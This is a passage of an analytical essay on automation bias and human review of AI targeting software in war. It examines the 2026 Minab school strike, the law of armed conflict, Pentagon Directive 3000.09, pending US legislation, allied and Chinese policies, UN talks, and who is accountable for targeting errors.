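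A much larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying on a single study.

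This is the best evidence so far that military personnel don't automatically defer to targeting software. But a difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer, not whether they catch its errors. Someone who hesitates over every AI recommendation will stop some correct strikes as well as some mistaken ones.

The Israeli result seems to conflict with Abraham's account of officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Both could be accurate, because people in an experiment know that researchers are watching and aren't working through a long list that their army has already told them they may adopt. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such quick checks were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They also point out that an organisation can instruct its staff, through its procedures, to trust software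 more than its accuracy warrants, so that the whole organisation relies on it too much even if no individual officer is biased towards machines.

Senior American officers also say they trust some AI systems more than others. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges rated imaginary AI systems in a war against a major opponent. Each officer saw nine scenarios, which varied features such as precision, purpose and degree of human control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. The officers also gave higher ratings to systems that did non-lethal work, left people some control or were under international regulation.

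These ratings measure what officers say they would trust, but officers may act differently when they are tired and have 200 targets to review. The scenarios also included each system's precision. In the field, officers may have only an old accuracy figure from a different place, so even those who want to match their trust to a system's precision may trust it too much or too little.

### When the system is usually right

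A more accurate system can make its users less watchful, since they see fewer failures and so have less reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Suppose targeting software is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and a wary reviewer catches 18 of those errors, so two get through. An update then reduces the errors to five. If the reviewer still catches 90 percent, one error gets through in every 200 cases. But if the reviewer relaxes and catches 40 percent, three get through in every 100, more than before the update. The commander might not notice that more errors are getting through, because the reviewer now reports two errors instead of 18.

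In this example, the update makes the final results worse only if the reviewer's catch rate falls below 60 percent. After a smaller drop, fewer errors would still get through than before, so the risk of a drop is no reason to keep a bad system. But a commander can't use the old catch rate to predict how many errors will get through after an update.

People also tend to miss things they rarely see, even when they don't place too much trust in a machine. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. An officer checking a machine's targets for the one in 100 that is wrong has a similar job, and will probably get less feedback than the volunteers.

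Trust can also carry over from one system to another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite research finding that drivers who first used a capable driver-assistance system tended to trust other systems that might be less capable. Soldiers who use excellent language models for writing and programming might likewise expect too much from a detector trained on a few thousand pictures of vehicles. I don't know of any military experiment that has tested this.

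### Lost skill

Even a watchful reviewer needs enough skill to recognise a mistake, and people may lose that skill if software does most of the work. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and all 228 people on board died. Automation had made stalls uncommon, so pilots had little practice handling them.

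Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the crash to illustrate this loss of skill, but the crew also faced many confusing alarms. Automation has made flying safer overall, so an airline can accept some loss of skill if the automation rarely fails and pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. An army has less reason to expect such reliability, because an enemy will try to make its software fail.

Today's experienced analysts learned by reading original reports and looking at unlabelled images. Their successors may start by approving lists made by software, and could do that for years without learning what an unreliable informant's report looks like. This would be a particular problem if a cyberattack disabled the software and the headquarters had to choose targets by hand, with 20 people instead of 2,000.

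Dobos and colleagues discuss a related worry that philosophers call moral deskilling. Soldiers who repeatedly leave difficult ethical decisions to software may lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, including later in civilian life. The concern is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. To test it, researchers would need to follow officers for years and occasionally ask them to judge cases without software.

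Preserving skill doesn't require people to have control at every moment. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can. Under the flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" but watch the launch closely.

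Kahn uses the example of automated catapult launches to argue that putting a person in front of a machine can give a false sense of security. That is right, but a catapult launch is unusually easy to automate well because engineers know exactly how the aircraft should behave, and the pilot will notice within seconds if it doesn't. A targeting officer often gets no such feedback, so the success of automated launches is little evidence of whether that officer should also leave the task to a machine.

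### What might help reviewers

Training is the most common proposal. The cadet study is encouraging, but a participant's background in AI made no significant difference in its statistical model, so lessons about AI may not explain why cadets did better. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could do harm by making novices overconfident. Operators would probably benefit more from practising with the system they will use and seeing the mistakes it makes. Patriot crews had plenty of drills, but drills that reward a fast response don't teach operators to question a classification.

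CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that each unit regularly renew its certification, share performance data with the system's testers and appoint an officer to record failures and mistakes. These recommendations are sensible and modelled partly on existing military safety programmes, but CSET presents no trial showing that they help reviewers catch more errors.

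Telling reviewers how often a system fails has somewhat better support. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The matched civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets responded sensibly to the label, but it gave them no useful information, because the researchers had randomised the advice and both advisers were wrong equally often. A failure rate helps reviewers only if it is accurate for the conditions in which they are using the system.

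Warnings to reviewers should be specific. The Australian cadets heard only that labels might be wrong, and they seem to have disregarded the correct ones too. If reviewers were told that the detector's labels are right three times in ten in snow and nine times in ten on clear days, they would have a reason to treat the two situations differently.

A headquarters could also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the software's answer. The aircraft experiments can't show whether this helps, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, offers some indirect support. It found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about a system's output and check it independently, but that some kinds of explanation can increase misplaced trust.

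Recording the first judgement would also let a commander see how often reviewers change their minds and whether they are right to do so. This takes longer and works only if a person can judge the evidence without the software. Nobody can read thousands of phone records and produce an independent risk score. In such cases, the reviewer could first see the most important calls, reports and photographs without the score, and decide whether they would justify an attack.

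Planted test cases would directly measure how well reviewers catch errors. Airport security services already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A targeting headquarters could add to the normal queue recommendations it knows are wrong, such as one that labels a tractor as a launcher or one that relies on a report with a false date.

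Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also reject 12 genuine recommendations that later prove wrong. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were probably about 20, and eight got through. This estimate is rough, because with 100 planted cases the true catch rate could plausibly be between 50 and 70 percent, but it is much better than assuming that reviewers catch everything. Frequent test cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare.

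None of the military experiments described here tested this method. It would add to the reviewers' workload, and the headquarters would need a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the fakes. Planted cases can include only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of, so a high score would not show that reviewers could catch an unfamiliar one.

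## What does the Minab school strike show?

American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Some commentators blame AI for the strike, while others think AI could have prevented it. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings, so most of what the public knows about the decision comes from anonymous officials.

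### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building used to be part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the base. Airwars (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found many signs that the building was a school. Satellite images showed coloured walls as early as 2018 and, more recently, playground markings. The school also had an entry in a local business listing and a website with photographs of its pupils.

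American planners rely on MIDB, a target database that dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that this tool had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, is years late in replacing it.

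Military staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning. Repeated reviews add little if every reviewer starts from the same wrong entry.

The age of the imagery may explain less of the error than it seems to. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had been standing for at least three years by then, so the imagery should already have shown a separate school. A reason to doubt the label may have helped the reviewers more than newer imagery.

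A long target list can contain many errors even if buildings change use slowly. Suppose one military building in 100 passes to civilian use each year. After ten years without updates, about 90 percent of the records would still be right (0.99^10), but a list of 1,000 would include about 96 buildings that were no longer military. The 1 percent rate is invented, and many of the first day's targets may have had newer records.

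### The warnings

The software that staff used to develop targets reportedly warned them about old intelligence. Reed (2026) reports in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto a strike list anyway. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

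American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it's unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

People would normally also look over each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they noticed something odd, they would ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had done so for Minab.

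### The attack and the death toll

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. American officials say the attacks on Iran began at 9:45 am local time, and a resident told Amnesty International (2026) that staff started calling parents at about 10. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembers the time as 11:16. Airwars reports that another teacher, Nasim Neyestani, made calls that got 14 of her 22 pupils home in time. She took the other eight to the prayer room, where a missile killed all nine.

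Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war. Most accounts mention two missiles, and some three. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded on 7 March that accurate guided weapons had hit the site and none had gone astray. A UN fact-finding mission found in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The missiles therefore seem to have worked properly and flown to the wrong coordinates.

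The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two sources also told Reuters (2026) that out-of-date intelligence appeared to be the cause.

Published death tolls range from 150 to 182.

| Who gave the toll | Number killed | Where it appears |
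|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | 150 students | Reuters |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 people | Human Rights Watch |
| Iranian state media | 168 people, most of them children | AP |
| Iranian state media, in another account | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including 120 pupils | Airwars |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children | Airwars |

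The last two figures are probably the most reliable. The prosecutor replaced the earlier figure of 168 after detailed investigations, and many families could identify their relatives only through DNA tests. The prosecutor's total also counts a six-month-old fetus. Airwars found names for all 157 people in its minimum count. The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes. Of those deaths, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

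### Rival accounts of AI's part

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, told Semafor in March that people were to blame. They said the naval base was probably a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance, from a list the military had built up over decades. They said the Pentagon uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, so AI had little to do with a building already on the list. The Washington Post (2026) had also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

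Bloomberg's September investigation gave AI a larger role. According to Erfan's (2026) newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, since the officials listed AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon hasn't officially blamed anything. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), in *Newsweek*, also mentions reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

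These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Semafor's sources mainly explained how the building got onto the target list, while Bloomberg's account also covers why nobody took it off. People could have made the original mistake, and officers could later have trusted Maven to present only valid targets. Semafor's sources also spoke months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, and much of what they described was normal practice rather than the handling of this target.

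"Over-reliance on AI" could mean several things. Maven may have ranked the school highly as a target, and officers may have accepted the ranking. Staff may have assumed that the software would catch old records. Or leaders may have cut the number of analysts because they expected software to do the work. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but those could include targets that analysts had listed years earlier. None of these accounts involves a model labelling the school as a military building.

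Officers could have both relied too much on the software and ignored its warnings if they accepted the target list but dismissed the alerts attached to it. People often trust a convenient output and click past an inconvenient one, so the same officer could do both.

The staff cuts affected the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, which the Pentagon had built up under a 2022 plan to reduce harm to civilians. Hegseth dramatically scaled the office back before the war, according to the NPR report *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (WYSU, 2026). A larger office might have caught the error, but I haven't seen evidence that its staff would have reviewed this building.

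The shortage of targeting specialists began much earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

### What the Pentagon has withheld

A general from outside Central Command led the formal inquiry and submitted a report in April. Central Command has held it since. An American official told CNN that the report was delayed because further investigation was needed, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

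In May, nearly three months after the attack, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the Minab strike "correlated" with an American one but didn't accept responsibility. Airwars also quotes him as calling the school "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base", though the wall had gone up about ten years earlier.

About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings that summer. Kaine asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens when they do. He set a deadline of 14 August for an answer. President Trump, who had initially blamed Iran, told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the elections of 3 November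 at the earliest. The document had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released it.

The military also skipped one of its usual checks after the strike. Analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, which showed that the United States had hit the school. The third stage, a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence, hadn't begun by early July. The American official said the formal inquiry was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

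The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the White House and the State Department rejected this finding, and the mission can't bring criminal cases. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Without American records, the mission could study the damage and the victims but was unlikely to find out what Maven had displayed.

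### Was it opacity, unseen error or speed?

For the people who approved the strike, Minab was a clear case of an unseen error. The wrong entry looked like the correct ones and passed several reviews. But an analyst had noticed the change in 2019, and the software had warned that the intelligence was old. That warning didn't show that there were children in the building, and if most of the first day's targets carried the same warning, it would have done little to single out the school.

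The strike is weak evidence about opaque models. Investigators seem to have traced the mistake to an old entry and a missing link between two databases, without having to interpret any model's weights. It's better evidence of two other kinds of opacity. The analyst knew something the approving officers didn't, and secrecy has since kept the explanation from Congress and the public.

Machine speed may explain why nobody rechecked the building just before the strike, but it can't explain why the entry stayed wrong for so long, because the military had almost seven years to act on the analyst's note. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that "mistakes will be made". He was speaking of AI targeting in general, and nobody has published the review time for the school.

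Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning and each needed 20 minutes of rechecking. The work would have taken 200 hours, or 20 hours for ten reviewers working at once. The United States chose when to start the war, and buildings don't move, so commanders could have struck the rechecked targets first and left the others until the next day. If so, the shortage of time was largely of their own making. Rechecking would have been less practical if thousands of targets had warnings or if each check took a day.

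A few records would do much to settle the argument about AI.

| Unpublished record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Maven's log for this target | Whether the software nominated or ranked the building, or only displayed an entry that people had made |
| What the approving officer saw | Whether the screen showed the warning and the date of the photograph |
| The times at which each review began and ended | Whether the school got a proper check or a few seconds |
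| The number of first-day targets with the same warning | Whether the warning stood out or officers had learned to ignore it |
| Any request for target vetting | Whether somebody skipped the step or carried it out badly |

If the log showed that Maven had moved the building up the list and an officer had approved it in ten seconds, the case would support the warnings about automation bias and speed. If it showed that people had listed, checked and approved the building themselves and used Maven only as a map, Minab would mostly be a case of bad record-keeping.

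### Could it have happened without AI?

The Minab school strike could almost certainly have happened without AI, because something very similar happened in Belgrade in 1999. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy and killed three people because planners thought the building belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that the military's databases still had the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer questioned the target before the attack but failed to stop it.

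AI may still have raised the number of such mistakes, because a headquarters that strikes more targets from the same outdated list will hit more wrong ones. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. Whether the larger number of strikes mattered at Minab depends on how high the building was on the list. A Revolutionary Guard naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would probably have been a target on the first day of a smaller campaign too.

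Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. But comparing images might not have worked, because a new photograph and one from 2019 would both have shown the same wall. The software would have needed a picture from before about 2016, and someone would have had to choose a comparison that far back.

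A search of public maps and listings looks more promising. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings, and that a search flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, perhaps because there is a shop next door. Reviewers would have about 59 flags to check. At 20 minutes each, ten people could finish in about two hours, a tenth of the time needed for the 600 warnings about old data. Reviewers would also find it much harder to dismiss a flag that mentions a school than one that mentions a date. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for such automatic checks, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for tools that help prevent harm to civilians.

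### Would an explanation have exposed the mistake?

An explanation of Maven's reasoning might have made the error more convincing. Suppose the software had recommended the building and explained that the target database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, that such facilities were a priority, and that a Tomahawk could reach it. This explanation could have accurately reported what produced the recommendation. An officer who read it would have found nothing wrong, because the reasoning followed correctly from a mistaken database entry.

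An account of where the information came from would have been more useful. It might have shown when someone last confirmed what the building was used for, whether the repeated reviews used new evidence, and which intelligence databases the software hadn't searched. An officer who saw that nobody had independently confirmed the entry for more than ten years would have had a reason to look for the school.

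But CNN's sources say commanders already had warnings about the age of the intelligence and went ahead. More detail might not have changed their minds. The software could instead have held back any target with an unresolved warning until a named officer rechecked the target or recorded a reason for proceeding. That would have made the warning harder to ignore, although officers in a hurry might have given the same reason for hundreds of targets.

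## What do law and policy require, and who answers for an error?

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, not on software. An officer who relies on an AI recommendation must therefore meet the same standard as one who doesn't. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified it, but its basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution are also customary law, which binds every state.

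### What an attacker has to know

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Under the protocol, a building or vehicle is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An officer therefore has to know the target's current use and what destroying it would achieve. A detector can flag something that looks like a launcher, but it can't determine whether a civilian lorry is carrying shells or flour. A database entry shows only what somebody believed at the last check.

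The rule is harder to apply to people. An officer may attack a member of the enemy's forces or a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting, but not somebody who merely works for the enemy's government. A high risk score from a system like Lavender doesn't establish that a person is a lawful target, because a militant's brother or regular taxi driver might score highly too. To comply, the officer needs to know what raised the score, or have other evidence of what the person does.

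The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023. Neither text gives a percentage, so attackers can't tell from a label marked "84%" whether the doubt is small enough to permit an attack.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Software can estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan, and no formula converts one into the other. An average can also mislead, as it could with the Israeli estimates of how many people were in a house. The house may hold ten people or none, but an officer who sees only the number 5 has no reason to wait and find out.

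The third duty is to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. Britain and several other states understand "feasible" to mean practicable given all the circumstances, including military ones. To verify a target, an officer has to know where each piece of evidence came from, to avoid counting one informant's report twice.

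AI can make this duty more demanding, because it changes what is feasible. If a search of public maps would flag possible schools on a list of 1,000 targets within hours, a commander can't easily argue that checking was impractical. A commander may be unable to call off an attack by a drone that is out of contact, and so has to do more of the checking before launch.

A wrong answer from software doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for laying waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark. Rendulic had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision by the facts as they appeared to him at the time. Lawyers still use this standard, but the belief must be reasonable. An officer can reasonably rely on software, as on a scout,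 if there are grounds to think it works in the conditions at hand. An officer who doesn't know how often the software is wrong or what it based its answer on has few such grounds.

The protocol also requires states to check whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. No court has settled whether this requirement covers targeting software. A state could argue that such software isn't a weapon and so needs no review, but that argument is weak where the software largely determines whom the weapon hits.

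### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgement by switching on a weapon for an hour in a particular valley, without approving any individual target. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't support this, because it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets without an operator.

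That approval has two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must agree. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks.

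A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from the approved ones. This rule is hard to apply to software that developers keep retraining. If each monthly update changed the results for a random 3 percent of images, the results for about 31 percent would have changed at least once within a year (1 − 0.97^12), though no single update looked substantial.

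The US Department of Defense directive also requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the possible consequences of a failure. Personnel must therefore be able to explain the technology, but the system itself doesn't have to give reasons for each target.

The directive doesn't cover Maven, because Maven isn't a weapon. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE wouldn't need senior review under it. Both are still subject to the law of war and to the Pentagon's general AI principles of 2020, under which relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. But the principles, unlike the directive's senior review, don't require three senior officials to approve a system before it enters service.

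In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, explains why the omission matters. He says planners now ask software which targets to attack, what to attack them with and how to carry out the strike. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. AI may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision.

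### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes the order's main purpose as faster adoption of AI. The order's timing worried some Democrats. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war.

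Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He said the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology and that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That is a fair point about weapons that miss or break down, because commanders notice those failures, but it is less reassuring about errors that nobody discovers.

The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

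### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could put these rules into law through the defence authorization act it passes every year, so that a defence secretary couldn't rewrite them by memorandum. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that the 2026 act already gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among that act's important provisions.

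For 2027, the House and Senate began with different approaches. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would specify which subjects the Pentagon's policy must cover and leave the content largely to the department. The Senate text sets more of the standards itself, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

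| | House subcommittee, May 2026 | Senate committee, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support software | The Pentagon must write a policy for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on force | No use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Human control | "Realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operators to intervene and override | Human supervision, a way to intervene or stop, and fail-safe manual control |
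| Records | "Appropriate" auditability and traceability | Records of target-selection data and logic |
| Failures | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing in its section on AI policy | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate |

The House version would do more to close the gap over decision support, because it names target development and the matching of weapons to targets. Clark called it a "big change". But it would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to finish and wouldn't require it to suspend any current programme in the meantime. Another section of the same text sets a goal of getting new AI models onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. That may be enough time for a security check, but it is very little time to find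 out how a model fails in snow or with contradictory reports.

The Senate requirement to record a system's "logic" would be easy to meet for a missile defence that follows written rules. For a trained detector, stored records would let investigators repeat the calculation but might not show why the detector produced that result.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. NOTUS points out that the Senate text doesn't define human judgement. An officer who gives each target 20 seconds could probably claim to have exercised it. The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut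 that office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary does include one unusual measure, which would put a senior official in charge of assessing whether AI is eroding essential military skills.

None of this was law on 8 December 2026, the date of a text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that was ready for introduction as a new bill. Negotiators often rewrite or drop a committee's provisions at this stage, so the final act may differ from the table, which shows what each panel wanted in the spring.

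### NATO, Britain and China

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Under one of them, "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of reviews and testing by the alliance or its members. The principles apply to all types of AI, including decision support. They therefore cover NATO's own version of Maven, a targeting system it bought in 2025 for its headquarters to use.

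British policy is more specific about who must understand what. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand both AI systems and their outputs, and that developers design systems to make this possible. An officer would need to understand the particular recommendation on the screen as well as neural networks in general. In 2024 the ministry turned its principles into a directive for staff, JSP 936, which requires teams to assess and document risks throughout a system's life. Britain also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but, like the United States, it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

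All three policies depend on the word "appropriate". This flexibility makes sense because a missile-defence crew and a planner with a week to spare need different things. But it also lets a commander who understands very little claim to understand enough. A more testable rule might require the approving officer to be able to name the evidence behind a target, the date of that evidence and the conditions in which the software is known to fail.

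China's official papers combine broad principles with a narrow definition. A 2021 position paper called for military AI to remain under human control. A 2022 working paper then separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it proposed to ban. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, needs no human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would not cover a drone with a working off switch. China publishes much less than the United States about how its armed forces test or approve such systems, so the two countries' practices are hard to compare.

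### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. The group's working text would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and limit the others, for example in their targets, duration and area of operation. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, 42 states said the text was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

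The treaty's members scheduled a review conference for 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider the group's work. They decide by consensus, so they cannot adopt a ban if Russia or the United States objects. Any new protocol would also bind only the states that later joined it.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority. In late 2025 more than 150 states supported a resolution urging the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but the Assembly could start separate treaty talks, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed out of that treaty, and the main developers of autonomous weapons might also stay out of a treaty on those weapons.

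Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out Maven and Lavender, because a person formally approves their targets. The General Assembly has therefore opened a second discussion, on all AI "in the military domain". In December 2024 it adopted a resolution, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, which affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life, from design to use. A follow-up in 2025 arranged further talks in Geneva. The Biden administration launched a non-binding declaration in 2023 that also covers decision support, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls on them to train personnel to avoid automation bias.

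### Who can be held to account

The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. This identifies who should be blamed, but whether anyone can be punished or made to pay depends on several separate bodies of law.

| Who | What someone must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The officer who approved the strike | Intent or knowledge, for most war crimes | An honest mistake is usually a defence |
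| The commander | That they ordered a crime, or knew or should have known that subordinates were committing one | Software can't commit a crime |
| The developer | A defect or a concealed fault | American courts protect military contractors |
| The state | That its forces broke international law | Few courts can hear the claim |

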